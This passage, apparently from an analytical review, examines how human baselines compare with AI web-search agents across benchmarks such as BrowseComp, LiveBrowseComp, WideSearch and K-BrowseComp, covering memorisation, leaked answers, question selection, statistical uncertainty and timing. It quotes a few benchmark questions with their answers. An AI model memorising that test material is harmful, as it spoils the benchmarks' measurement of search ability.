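This means mistakes come in groups. Overlooking one leg of a tour loses dozens of rows at once, and misunderstanding a column heading makes the whole column wrong. This grouping also explains how people could complete 20% of the tables with an average cell score of only 82.4. If their errors had been spread evenly over the tables, they would have completed none. Allowing one or two wrong cells per table would therefore have raised the human success rate less than the arithmetic suggests.

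The agents also score much higher on individual cells than on larger units. In *Ko-WideSearch*, a similar Korean benchmark from June 2026, one result was 92.8 for cells and 53.7 for rows. With eight cells per row, randomly scattered errors would produce about the same drop (0.928⁸ ≈ 55%). The agents mostly found the right items and filled in standard entries such as dates and names correctly, but they often failed on cells that needed free text.

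Repeated attempts improve a model's score on individual cells much more than its chance of getting a whole table right. Wong and colleagues ran Kimi K2 128 times on each task and kept its best result. Its cell score rose to nearly 80, close to the human average, but it produced a completely correct table for fewer than 20% of the tasks. The model could evidently find most of the facts at some point, but rarely all of them in the same run.

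A strict rule also magnifies mistakes in the answer key and in the grading. If one cell in a thousand is wrong in the key, an average Chinese table contains about two errors, and a solver with every fact right would fail. WideSearch's automatic grader agreed with human experts on 98% of items, which is excellent for scoring cells, but in a table of 1,000 cells even a small part of the remaining 2% could make a perfect answer fail. Some of the 80% human failure rate may come from such errors, though errors on this scale can't explain a cell score of 78.

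Which score matters depends on how the user will use the table. A job seeker who gets 90% of the suitable vacancies has most of what they need. An analyst who has to name every company that meets a revenue threshold can't use a list that is 90% right without checking it, and may have to repeat the whole search to find the missing companies.

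## Unequal search tools and remembered answers

In most of these studies, people search with an ordinary browser and a public search engine, while agents use software tools built for them. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* had three tools. The first sent a query to a search service and returned up to ten results. The second took a web address and a note of what the agent was looking for, and returned a summary of the page tailored to that note. The third ran Python code.

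Such tools make some work easier for an agent than for a person. An agent with Python can accurately count how often 괜찮아 appears in hundreds of song lyrics, and it never has to read a long page to the end to find out that the page is useless. But a text summary leaves out most of what a person sees on a map, and it may omit a detail that would have redirected the search.

Small changes to an agent's tools can also shift its score. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), from Databricks AI Research, tested agents on 133 questions about nearly a century of US Treasury Bulletins, many of them scans full of complicated tables. A person who can see the printed tables doesn't need them converted, but converting the documents to a more structured format raised the agents' scores by a relative average of 16%, which would take an agent from 34% to about 40%.

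### The same search tool for both

Two studies gave people and agents the same search tool, but both used fixed document collections, so neither tested open-web search. Such a collection is certain to contain the answer, every document opens, and nobody has to judge whether a website is reliable. *OfficeQA Pro* suggests how much this matters. Leading models with web access answered fewer than 12% of its questions, while agents given the bulletins themselves averaged 34%.

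The larger study, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), used 500 questions about 800 PDFs, including annual reports, court papers, menus and handwritten forms. One question was how many days a piano sale at the New Virginia Hotel was due to last, and the answer is in an advertisement on a crowded newspaper page. People and agents used the same keyword search, which ranks pages by how well their words match the query.

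People and the best agent, based on Gemini 3 Pro, both scored 82.2%. The table also shows questions whose evidence is spread over several pages.

| Solver | All questions | Several pages of one document | Several documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.2% | 79.6% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 66.8% | 73.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.6% | 66.8% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 60.1% | 74.0% |
| People given the right pages | 99.4% | 100% | 98.0% |

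People could open a document and leaf through it, but agents could not, although the study describes both as working under identical constraints. Each search gave an agent images of the five best-matching pages, and it had to search again to see any other page. People's clearest lead over the agents was on questions that need several pages of one document, where leafing through would help most. On questions that need several documents, people did no better than Gemini and worse than Claude.

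People also answered about half of the questions correctly with a single search, compared with about 12% for Gemini, which caught up only when it could take about nine steps. Part of this gap probably comes from the page viewer too, because a person who had the right document but the wrong page could turn to the right one, while Gemini had to search again. The difference in finding the right document was much smaller, with people's first search bringing it up about 80% of the time and Gemini's about 70%.

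To compare how people and agents use repeated searches, the study ordered each solver's questions from fewest steps to most. It then kept a running total of how far the solver was ahead of or behind its own average accuracy, and measured the gap between the total's highest and lowest points. The gap was 14.6 questions for people, 25.8 for Gemini and 73.2 for GPT-5 Mini. A large gap usually means that the solver does well when it finds the answer quickly and badly when it has to keep going. The study attributes people's small gap to better judgment about when more searching is worthwhile. That may be right, but even a sensible searcher will do somewhat worse on questions that take many searches, because those tend to be harder, so the smallest possible gap isn't the ideal.

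People and Gemini had equal scores but often solved different questions. People alone solved 54 and Gemini alone solved 53. Since people failed on 86, both must have failed on 33 and succeeded on about 360. If their failures were unrelated, about 15 shared failures would be expected. Some questions are therefore hard for both, but the overlap is modest, and models with similar scores solved and failed the same questions considerably more often. HyperBrowseComp found hints of the same pattern in thirty questions, and 500 questions are much more convincing evidence. The study apparently gave each question to only one person, so it can't show whether two people's results would have matched more closely.

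Most human errors came after people had found the right page. They found it but answered incorrectly on 9.4% of all questions, and failed to find it on only 2.2%. One person, asked which trousers an employer prohibited, listed the ones it allowed. When people were given the right pages at the start, they made almost no mistakes, so searching seems to take attention away from reading.

The way the researchers chose the questions lowered the models' scores more than people's. A fifth of the test consists of questions that at most 10% of a group of 16 models had solved, and Gemini 3 Pro was in that group. On a random selection of questions, Gemini might have outscored people.

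The second study, *AGORA* (2026), covers workplace documents and had a different result. Graduate researchers answered 40 questions using only a text editor, whose search function ran on the same search program as the agents'. They got 33 right (82.5%), while the best model got 24 of the same questions right (60.0%). The margin of error on the difference is about 19 percentage points, so the people were probably better, but their lead could be anything from a few points to more than forty.

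The researchers chose the 40 questions so that each model scored about the same on them as on the whole benchmark, which guards against a sample that happens to be hard for models. The annotators later reworked every question using the reference reasoning and confirmed all 40 stored answers, including those they had first got wrong. Few of the open-web studies checked human errors this carefully.

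*AGORA*'s questions require solvers to reconcile figures across files and do arithmetic, whereas about 83% of the questions in the larger collection need only one page. That may be why people led in one study and tied in the other. The best agent did not clearly beat people in either study, whereas agents do on BrowseComp. Better tools might therefore explain some of the agents' lead on BrowseComp, but the kind of question might too, and BrowseComp's questions also let agents rely more on what they already know.

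### What models can answer without searching

Models can answer from memory even when the document collection is fixed. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, models that saw none of the documents answered 9% to 15% of the questions correctly. About three percentage points of this came from lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. The rest apparently came from training, since the documents are public. GPT-5, for instance, correctly gave 1934 as the year a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened.

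A model's closed-book score is the share of questions it answers correctly without web access. *LiveBrowseComp* measured this score for six models on BrowseComp and three other benchmarks, including GAIA. The researchers removed all tools and instructed the models to check each clue against their internal knowledge, commit to a candidate that fitted most of the clues, and guess if unsure. On BrowseComp, the scores ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. On BrowseComp-ZH, Kimi K2.6 scored 62.0%.

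These scores are pass@4, but The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* doesn't mention the four attempts when it reports that MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions "from memory alone". A model that succeeds at least once in four tries on 44.5% of the questions could average as little as 11% on a single try. The 44.5% should therefore be compared with MiniMax's pass@4 with tools, 73.0%, rather than with the BrowseComp trainers' 25%, which comes from one attempt per question.

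It also isn't clear which questions the 44.5% refers to. *LiveBrowseComp* attributes it to BrowseComp in one place and in another to BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of BrowseComp with a fixed library of documents.

A model can answer questions closed-book without having memorised the benchmark. Someone who knows a great deal about linguists might guess the author of the conference paper in OpenAI's sample question from the two universities alone. A model trained on much of the web can make similar guesses about cricket, school ceremonies and film production. Few people could do so across all these subjects, and none of the human studies described here measured how many questions their participants could answer before searching.

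### Searching when the evidence is missing

A second test used the library of BrowseComp-Plus, whose documents are labeled by whether they support the answer. The researchers removed every supporting document, leaving irrelevant ones and ones that looked relevant but didn't help. The models could search as usual but could not find support for the right answer.

All six models did worse than without search. MiniMax M2.5 scored 8.0%, down from 44.5%, and Kimi K2.6 scored 2.3%, down from 25.5%. The average pass@4 score dropped from 26.1% to 6.2%. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that agents mostly use search to confirm answers they have already thought of, and struggle when they find no confirmation.

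The instructions may explain part of the drop. In the closed-book test, the models were told to guess. The search agents were instead given standard instructions to research rigorously, use several credible sources, and answer once they had gathered enough information. An agent following these instructions may reasonably abandon a hunch for which it has found no support, as a careful person would, especially after reading several pages that seemed to point to a different answer. Repeating the search test with the instruction to guess would show how much of the drop remains.

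The records of the agents' searches are more direct evidence. More than half of the queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in anything it had found. Good human searchers also start from guesses, though. Faced with the conference question, a person would probably think of a likely researcher and then look up where she studied. A more worrying weakness is that when a search did return a supporting document, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

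### Questions about recent events

If agents rely on what they learned in training, they should do worse on facts too new for them to have learned. Each of the 335 questions in LiveBrowseComp, which leaves out well-known events, depends on something published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. One question asks for the title of a film about diaspora from two production companies, one of them named after a budgeting method that starts every cycle from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

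Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the models did much worse than on BrowseComp, while the people who tried both sets did equally well on both. The table shows the people and six of the eleven models, whose scores are averages over four attempts.

| Solver | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
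| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |

On BrowseComp, all eleven models beat people, by 21 to 47 percentage points. On the recent questions, the best model was 12 points ahead of people and three were slightly behind. Most of the models' lead in this study disappears when the questions concern things they can't remember. The paper's abstract gives the fall in the models' scores as 25 to 40 points, but its results show falls of 14 to 36.

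The models' ranking also changed. DeepSeek v3.2 came last of the eleven on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. A developer who picks a model by its BrowseComp score may be choosing partly for information the model learned in training.

This comparison depends heavily on the human scores, but the paper doesn't say how many people took part or how many questions they answered. If they answered 100 from each set, for example, the difference between 30% and 31% would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so the new questions could be noticeably harder than the old ones. Even then, the extra difficulty probably wouldn't explain a fall of 30 points.

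The two sets may differ in search coverage as well as in memory. A search service may cover a three-week-old page about an obscure film less well than a ten-year-old page. The agents all used the same search service, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation, and people may have used a different one. The agents also had a basic set-up, and newer models with better software would probably score higher on both benchmarks.

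*EvoBrowseComp* supports the finding that models can rarely answer questions about new facts from memory. An automated system builds its 800 questions from newly published information and discards facts that are already widely covered. No model reached 50% with web tools or 11% without them. Because people don't have to write the questions, the researchers can easily replace old ones. HyperBrowseComp removes questions that models answered without web access, but this protection is less lasting because a later model may remember more.

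LiveBrowseComp's questions are about recent events, but they are public, and a model trained after their release could learn both the events and the answers. The benchmark would then no longer show whether a model searched for an answer or remembered it, unless the researchers keep writing new questions.

### Leaked answers

Having seen a benchmark's answers is a different advantage from having broad knowledge. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can spread to papers, blog posts and data-sharing sites. A model may learn them in training, which raises its closed-book score, or an agent may find them while searching. The second problem, often called search-time contamination, can affect even a model that never saw the benchmark in training, and testing the model without web access won't reveal it.

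Leaked answers don't usually affect a benchmark's first human baseline, because researchers collect it before they publish the questions. BrowseComp's trainers could not have found a leaked answer in a paper about BrowseComp, but an agent tested a year later could, as could the people who tried the same questions for LiveBrowseComp. The answer to the Korean song question can now be looked up too, because the paper that introduced K-BrowseComp prints it with the question.

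Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score for three unintended answers, and the score barely changed, so those answers can't explain why agents do so much better than people. Undetected leaks could have a larger effect, particularly on GAIA, where many answers are public.

Researchers can keep the answers private, as *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* does for its test questions, or block sites known to carry them. If they block sites, they have to keep doing so as new copies appear. Blocking also makes the agent's web slightly different from the one people searched, though this hardly matters if the blocked pages contain only the benchmark.

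### Whether memory should count

For someone who wants a correct answer, it matters little whether the agent found it or remembered and then checked it, and remembering is often faster. Human participants may also use whatever they know. On this view, BrowseComp's ordinary scores compare models and humans fairly, and taking memory away from the model would be like testing a reference librarian only on subjects she had never studied.

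The argument fails if the aim is to compare how well people and agents search. Memory helps only with what was in the training data, so a high score on old facts is a poor guide to how an agent will do on last week's news or a company's private files. An agent that remembers an answer but can't find a source for it also leaves the user to check it. LiveBrowseComp's results suggest that reliance on memory is a practical problem, because agents that were far ahead of people on BrowseComp were only slightly ahead, or behind, on new facts.

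Both uses are legitimate, so it makes sense to report a closed-book score next to the ordinary one. Subtracting one from the other would understate the agent's searching, because it could have found some of the remembered answers on the web too. MiniMax M2.5 gained 28.5 percentage points from tools and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 49.4, but MiniMax had already answered more questions without tools, so it had less room to improve. If both kept every answer they already knew, MiniMax solved about 51% of the remaining questions by searching and DeepSeek about 62%, a much smaller difference than the raw gains suggest.

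People could also be scored on only the questions that no model could answer from memory. The trainers may have scored below 25% on these, because models probably remember more about well-known subjects, which are also easier for people to look up. Comparing people and agents on these questions would show how much of the agents' lead on BrowseComp comes from searching.

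## Why human scores differ so much between benchmarks

Human scores on open-web tasks range from 0% to 92%. The table lists the main studies from highest score to lowest. A dash marks a missing figure. The range after a human score shows the uncertainty from the limited number of questions. The last column gives agent scores only where agents answered the same or nearly the same questions as the humans.

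| Benchmark | Year | People | Questions | Time limit | Human score (95% range) | Agent, same questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 2023 | 2 annotators per question | About 424 valid drafts | – | 92% (90–94%) | – |
| BEARCUBS | 2025 | Volunteers, authors, 3 hired | 111 | Could give up after 15 min | 85% (77–90%) | ChatGPT Agent, 66% |
| MERRIN | 2026 | 5 | 50 | – | 71% (58–82%) | – |
| BrowseComp-V³ | 2026 | – | 300 | 30 min | 68% (63–73%) | GPT-5.2 Thinking, 39% |
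| Mind2Web 2 | 2025 | 7 | 30, three attempts each | 1 hour | 54% | – |
| HyperBrowseComp | 2026 | Native speakers | 30 | Could give up after 1 hour | 50% (33–67%) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 43% |
| LiveBrowseComp | 2026 | – | – | At least 2 hours before giving up | 31% | – |
| K-BrowseComp, machine-written | 2026 | 4 | 30 | 30 min | 27% (14–44%) | GPT-5.5, 37% |
| BrowseComp | 2025 | Trainers | 1,255 attempts | About 2 hours | 25% (23–28%) | Deep Research, 52% |
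| EvoBrowseComp | 2026 | 6 | Sample from 800 | 2 hours | 22% | – |
| WideSearch | 2025 | 10 | 20 | None | 20% (8–42%) | – |
| K-BrowseComp, human-written | 2026 | Same 4 | 30 | 30 min | 3% (1–17%) | GPT-5.5, 50% |
| VeriWeb | 2025 | 5 | 50 | 12 min | 0% (0–7%) | – |

Time limits explain only part of this range. People had thirty minutes per question on both BrowseComp-V³ and K-BrowseComp, yet they scored 68% on the first and 27% and 3% on the two halves of the second. The kind of question probably matters most. Questions in GAIA and BEARCUBS usually indicate where to start looking, while those in BrowseComp and K-BrowseComp usually don't. Scoring matters too, since WideSearch's participants had unlimited time but failed a task if one cell in their table was wrong.

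*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* repeats Firestone's (2020) distinction between performance and competence. A score reflects how researchers ran the test as well as what participants can do. For web search, it also reflects how researchers picked the questions, how many they used and who answered them.

### How choosing the questions changes the score

A selection effect is a change in a score caused by how the benchmark's builders chose which questions to keep. Suppose they have 100 valid draft questions. A typical participant has a 90% chance of solving each of the 40 easy ones, 50% for each of the 30 medium ones and 10% for each of the 30 hard ones. People would average 54% on the full set. The table shows roughly how many questions would survive three different rules, and how new participants of the same ability would score on them. The last column assumes that a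 model fails half the questions at every difficulty level.

| | All drafts | Keep if two people both succeed | Keep if one person fails | Keep if a model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 32 | 4 | 20 |
| Medium | 30 | 8 | 15 | 15 |
| Hard | 30 | 0 | 27 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 46 | 50 |
| Human score | 54% | 82% | 30% | 54% |

In the last column, the model scores zero on the attempts used for filtering, but the human score doesn't change because the example assumes that a question's difficulty for the model is unrelated to its difficulty for people. If the model tended to fail the questions that people fail, filtering would lower the human score too. The human score would fall to 30% if the model and people had the same chance of success at each level.

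GAIA's rule is a looser version of the first, because Mialon and colleagues could also keep a question that one annotator got wrong. In the example, this rule would keep 68 questions, and new participants would score 70% on them. The annotators' own answers would score 80%, because the rule used those answers to select the questions. GAIA's 92% also comes from answers used to select the questions, but selection probably raised it by much less than in the example, since many of the rejected drafts were faulty rather than hard.

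BrowseComp's screening lowered the human score, but its check was mild because it allowed only ten minutes, while trainers later had two hours. LiveBrowseComp's check was stricter because three people had to fail each question. If the builders in the example used that rule, new participants would score 16%.

K-BrowseComp's machine-written questions come closest to the last column, because a question was kept only if both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini failed it. Lee and colleagues therefore report no score for GPT-5.4-mini on these questions, although it solved 31% of the human-written ones. GPT-5.5 wasn't used for filtering, but its score on the full sets also fell, from 46% on the human-written questions to 26% on the machine-written ones. GLM-5.1 dropped from 31% to 19%. Weaker models' scores fell little or even rose. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stayed at 11%, and K-EXAONE rose from 10% to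 13%. The filter seems to have removed mainly questions that capable models can solve, few of which the weaker models could have solved anyway.

Human scores rose instead, from 1 correct answer in 30 to 8 in 30. If the two sets were equally hard for people, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2.6% of the time, so the difference is probably real. Discarding questions that models solve can't by itself make the remaining ones easier for people, so a more likely reason is how Claude Code wrote the questions. It started from a single web page, and 59 of the 100 questions rely on models' tendency to misread tables, lists and databases, which people usually read correctly once they reach the right page.

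The topics also changed. Entertainment fell from 36% of the human-written questions to 9% of the machine-written ones, while science and technology rose from 7% to 33%. GPT-5.5 solved 51% of the human-written questions on entertainment but only 25% of those on science and technology. If those rates held for the machine-written questions, the change of topics would account for about seven of the twenty points it lost. This is a rough estimate, because the 25% comes from twenty questions.

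### How uncertain a score from thirty questions is

Lee and colleagues would probably have got a somewhat different human score with a different thirty questions. The textbook margin of error works badly for a result like 1 in 30. It gives 3.3% plus or minus 6.4 percentage points, so the range starts below zero.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem. It contains every true success rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share *p̂*, where *n* is the number of questions:

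|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This interval uses the standard error at the assumed true rate instead of the observed one, which keeps it between 0% and 100%. For 1 correct answer in 30, the interval runs from about 0.6% to 16.7%. If the true rate were 16.7%, the standard error would be 6.8 points, so the observed 3.3% would be 1.96 standard errors below the true rate. For GPT-5.5's 15 correct answers in 30, the interval runs from about 33% to 67%.

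Those two intervals don't overlap, and the matched questions are even stronger evidence that GPT-5.5 did better. It must have solved at least 14 questions that people missed, while people solved at most one that it missed. If both were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand. On the machine-written questions, the intervals overlap (14–44% for people and 22–55% for GPT-5.5), so that sample can't show which is better.

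Chance can also explain small differences in small tests of agents. Lee and colleagues raised the limit from ten searches to 20 for two models weaker than GPT-5.5, using a sample of 100 questions. K-EXAONE's score rose from 12% to 16%, while Gemma 4 31B's fell from 29% to 28%. Both changes could be due to chance, so the test doesn't settle whether the limit lowered GPT-5.5's score.

More questions narrow the interval, but slowly. For a score near 50%, the margin is about 10 points either way with 100 questions, and narrowing it to 5 points takes nearly 400. The interval also depends slightly on the method used. For WideSearch's 4 successes in 20, the Wilson method gives 8–42%, while a more cautious calculation gave the 6–44% quoted earlier. No formula of this kind corrects for selection, so GAIA's narrow interval is probably centred too high.

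### Skilled searchers or easy questions

The Wilson interval assumes that all attempts are independent, which isn't true of attempts by the same person. If people's long-run scores on the same questions had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of four randomly chosen people would have a margin of error of about 10 points from the choice of people alone, even if each answered a thousand questions.

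When one person attempts each question once, a wrong answer can mean that the question is hard or that this person searches badly. If K-BrowseComp's best searcher happened to get more of the machine-written questions, that explains some of the difference between 8 and 1. Publishing each person's score would help only a little, because even if all four were equally good and answered fifteen questions each, one could get none right by chance and another four or five. Aji and colleagues acknowledge that individual skill is hard to analyse in their study too, since people search in different ways.

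Several people have to attempt the same questions to separate skill from difficulty. On Mind2Web 2, at least one of three people succeeded on 83% of the tasks. If each person had an independent 54% chance on every task, that figure would be 90%. Some tasks are therefore probably hard for everybody, although the gap is only two tasks out of thirty.

Researchers in other fields have collected much larger human baselines. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) tested how well people and AI systems learn the rules of small simulated worlds. The researchers recruited 517 people and collected 20 attempts at each problem. Scores varied widely even after they screened out inattentive participants, and they attributed much of this variation to effort rather than ability.

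They then defined "human" performance as the 80th percentile of the attempts at each problem, to represent an engaged person. This choice can change a score a lot. If a quarter of people could solve each question on a web-search benchmark, the average person would score 25%. The 80th-percentile "human" would score 100%, even if no individual came close to that, because the best fifth of attempts at every question would succeed.

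### What published guidance recommends

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends giving people and machines the same trials, recruiting enough participants from outside the research team, running a pilot first and reporting how much people's performance varies. In its demonstration, 134 people learned to recognise unfamiliar computer-generated objects, with 50 responses to each trial.

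Some of their advice fits web search poorly. They suggest leaving out trials so hard or frustrating that people lose interest. If OpenAI had dropped the questions on which BrowseComp's trainers gave up, the human score would have been 86% instead of 25%.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), proposes testing a large sample of people who are demographically representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Participants would get the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system, and researchers would report the share of participants the system beats. This is the right design for claims about the average person, such as the one in GAIA's abstract, but someone deciding whether to hire a professional researcher would learn more from a sample of professional researchers.

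*STREAM (ChemBio)* also recommends reporting how researchers motivated participants and how long participants actually spent on a typical question. Citing K. Wei and colleagues (2025), it advises calculating the necessary sample size before starting. *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of decisions about when to follow or break a rule, used separate groups for quality control and the human baseline. Three annotators checked the material, and for the baseline, seven people judged each of 1,200 scenarios.

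The table applies the main recommendations to the open-web studies. It names only clear cases, so some studies are missing from some rows.

| Recommendation | Met by | Not met by |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who didn't write or check the benchmark's questions | WideSearch, VeriWeb's timed test | GAIA, BrowseComp, BEARCUBS in part |
| Same questions for people and agents | K-BrowseComp, HyperBrowseComp, BEARCUBS, BrowseComp-V³, VeriWeb; BrowseComp almost | Mind2Web 2, WideSearch, MERRIN |
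| Several people per question | Mind2Web 2, GAIA | K-BrowseComp |
| Number of participants stated | K-BrowseComp, EvoBrowseComp, MERRIN, Mind2Web 2, VeriWeb, WideSearch | BrowseComp-V³, LiveBrowseComp |
| Uncertainty of the human score stated | Mind2Web 2 in part | GAIA, K-BrowseComp, HyperBrowseComp |
| Participants' pay stated | BEARCUBS, VeriWeb | K-BrowseComp |
| Same search tools for people and agents | None | All |
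| Large, representative sample | None | All |

BrowseComp's trainers didn't attempt their own questions, so its failure in the first row is less serious than GAIA's. Having people and agents share a search tool isn't always desirable, because a person restricted to an agent's text-only tool wouldn't be searching the way people normally do.

Reporting is also patchy outside web search. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three AI developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM's criteria. The developers included many of the recommended details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

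### Whether a small baseline is better than none

One can argue that good baselines are expensive and that a rough one is still better than guessing. Cowley and colleagues concede that money and the availability of participants limit researchers, and they could collect 50 responses per trial because each trial was short. A web-search study with 100 questions, three people per question and a thirty-minute limit could take up to 150 hours of work, or $3,750 in wages at $25 an hour. A two-hour limit would raise the maximum to $15,000. Testing agents is also expensive, and Aji and colleagues limited their main study to five models because a single run could take days and use hundreds of millions of tokens.

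A small human baseline is useful when the difference in scores is large. Thirty questions were enough to show that K-BrowseComp's four participants did far worse than GPT-5.5 on the human-written questions under the test's conditions. Without that test, readers might have assumed that native speakers would find the answers easily. But thirty questions are too few to rank two solvers with similar scores, and it is harmful to quote a small baseline as if it could. Rushed or poorly motivated participants can also make an AI system look more capable than it is.

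STREAM accepts cost as a reason for omitting a human baseline if the developer explains this, ideally with a rough cost estimate, and offers another point of comparison. Omitting the baseline in this way is better than reporting a human score from an unknown number of people working under unknown conditions.

Many improvements take little work. Researchers can calculate a Wilson interval in a minute, and they can score the agent separately on the questions that people answered without any new runs. They can also publish every attempt under an anonymous participant number. K-BrowseComp could have given three questions each to twenty people instead of dividing its sixty attempts among four. Recruitment would have taken more work, but the paid search time would have been about the same. In the earlier example, this would reduce the margin of error due to the choice of people from about 10 points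 to about 4, and nobody would have had to search for hours on end.

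## How long people and agents take to find an answer

Most of the human studies described so far recorded time as a by-product of measuring accuracy, but HST-Bench uses the time a person takes to solve a task as the measure of its difficulty (HST stands for "human solution time"). *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (Alazraki, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the benchmark to study which tasks a small, cheap AI model can handle and which need a large one. Of its 753 tasks, 354 are questions to answer by searching the web and the rest are coding problems.

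### What the stopwatch measured

The annotators were paid graduates in computer science or a related field, and at least three of them worked independently on each task. For a search task, they read the question slowly, started a stopwatch, searched with Google or Bing as fast as they could without losing accuracy, and stopped it as soon as they found the answer.

The recorded time leaves out reading the question, opening a search engine and typing the answer. Annotators had a search engine ready beside the question and could paste the question into it or answer from memory. The rules barred chatbots but let annotators take an answer from the AI-written summary above the search results, which MERRIN's participants could not use.

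These details matter most for short tasks. One example in the instructions is the question of whether *Titanic* or *Clueless* came out first, with a listed time of 17 seconds. Reading the question and typing the answer might add another five seconds, which would make almost no difference to a half-hour search.

The table shows how long the search tasks took people, and how well the largest AI model in the study did on them.

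| Average human time | Search tasks | Main source of questions | Largest model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 seconds | 80 | PopQA and SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 87.5% |
| 6 to 30 seconds | 80 | HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 87.5% |
| 30 seconds to 2.5 minutes | 80 | HotpotQA | 68.8% |
| 2.5 to 12.5 minutes | 82 | GAIA | 32.9% |
| 12.5 to 60 minutes | 32 | Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 12.5% |

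About two-thirds of the tasks took people two and a half minutes or less, so most of HST-Bench is far easier than BrowseComp. The model's score falls as human time rises, which supports using time as a measure of difficulty. However, the kind of question also changes, since every task in the slowest group is a chemistry or biology question, and people may have spent much of the time working out the science rather than searching.

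For 80 of the 82 tasks in the fourth group, Alazraki and colleagues reused the times published with GAIA instead of measuring their own. They describe these times as coming from proficient users who solved the questions independently. If the times came from GAIA's question writers instead, they are too short.

The annotators' times agreed well, scoring 0.83 where 1 is perfect agreement, but one person could still have taken twice as long as another on the same question. Measures of this kind compare the disagreement within a task with the differences between tasks, and these tasks range from a few seconds to nearly an hour.

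The team also applied a rule to remove any time more than two standard deviations from the task's average. The rule couldn't have removed anything, because each task had only three recorded times, and no time can be that far from the average, however extreme it is, unless the task has at least six.

### Why averages mislead when searches fail

HST-Bench keeps only the times of correct answers, and the team collected attempts until each task had at least three. This excludes little data on easy questions. But if one person in four succeeds, as on BrowseComp, it would take about twelve attempts to get three correct times, and the nine failures would be left out. *Think Fast* (2026), which studies how long a task AI models can do without writing out their reasoning, also based its human times on correct attempts. These made up 495 of 733 attempts, so about a third were excluded.

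Suppose ten people each search for the answer to a different question. Four find it, after 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes. The other six stop unsolved at 60 minutes. There are at least four ways to summarise how long this took:

| What someone might want to know | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How long did a successful search take? | (10 + 20 + 30 + 40) / 4 | 25 minutes |
| How long did an attempt last? | (100 + 6 × 60) / 10 | 46 minutes |
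| How long until half the questions were solved? | Only four of ten were | Unknown, but over 60 minutes |
| How much work did each solved question cost? | 460 / 4 | 115 person-minutes |

Statisticians call the six 60-minute times censored, because they show only that those searches would have taken longer than an hour. The 46-minute average counts those searches as finished at 60 minutes, so it understates how long searching takes. The 25-minute average leaves them out and understates it further.

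A strict time limit lowers the average time for successful searches because it excludes people who would have succeeded later. Suppose nine people each search for an answer. Three succeed within 30 minutes, taking 20 minutes on average, and two more succeed after 80 and 110 minutes. The average for successful searches would be 20 minutes with a 30-minute limit and 50 minutes with a two-hour limit, even though nobody searched more slowly.

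The 115 person-minutes figure is the useful one for someone paying researchers by the hour, because they pay for the failed searches too. Someone with a deadline needs to know what share of questions people can solve by then, and none of the four figures gives that share.

Agents' average times have the same problem, and the effect differs between models. *ClawBench* (2026) tested agents on 153 everyday online tasks with a 30-minute limit. GLM-5's successful runs typically took 18 minutes, but its failed runs went on until the limit, and 48% of all its runs timed out. Claude Haiku 4.5 took about ten minutes whether it succeeded or failed, and only 2% of its runs timed out. More time might therefore help GLM-5, but probably not Haiku. People were faster than both models, taking a median of under four and a half minutes.

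### When people choose to stop

A fixed cut-off makes censored times fairly easy to interpret. If everyone without an answer has to stop at 60 minutes, the share solved within 20, 40 or 60 minutes is known exactly. K-BrowseComp's 44 unanswered attempts all ran to its 30-minute limit, so the share solved within any time up to 30 minutes is also known.

People who give up voluntarily are harder to correct for. Suppose three of the six unsuccessful people in the example give up after 15 minutes, and the other three search for the full hour. Nobody knows whether the first three would have succeeded in the remaining 45 minutes. The share of questions people can solve within an hour could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if none of the three would have succeeded, to 70%, if all of them would have.

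The usual correction, the Kaplan–Meier method, assumes that people who leave would have done as well from then on as those who stay. After the first success, 90% of the questions are unsolved. Three people then leave, so six are still searching. The next success reduces the unsolved share by a sixth, the one after that by a fifth, and the last by a quarter:

0.9 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.45

The method thus estimates that people would solve 55% within an hour. This assumes that the three who left would have done as well as those who stayed. But people usually give up on a search because they have no lead, so the three would probably have done worse. The 55% is therefore probably too high, though the recorded times aren't enough to work out by how much.

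Some participants in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which compares AI systems with people on programming work, gave up on tasks that seemed within their ability. The study had encouraged them to abandon tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time. Its human times include only successful attempts, and the paper acknowledges that it is unclear how the abandoned attempts affect those times.

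### HyperBrowseComp's times

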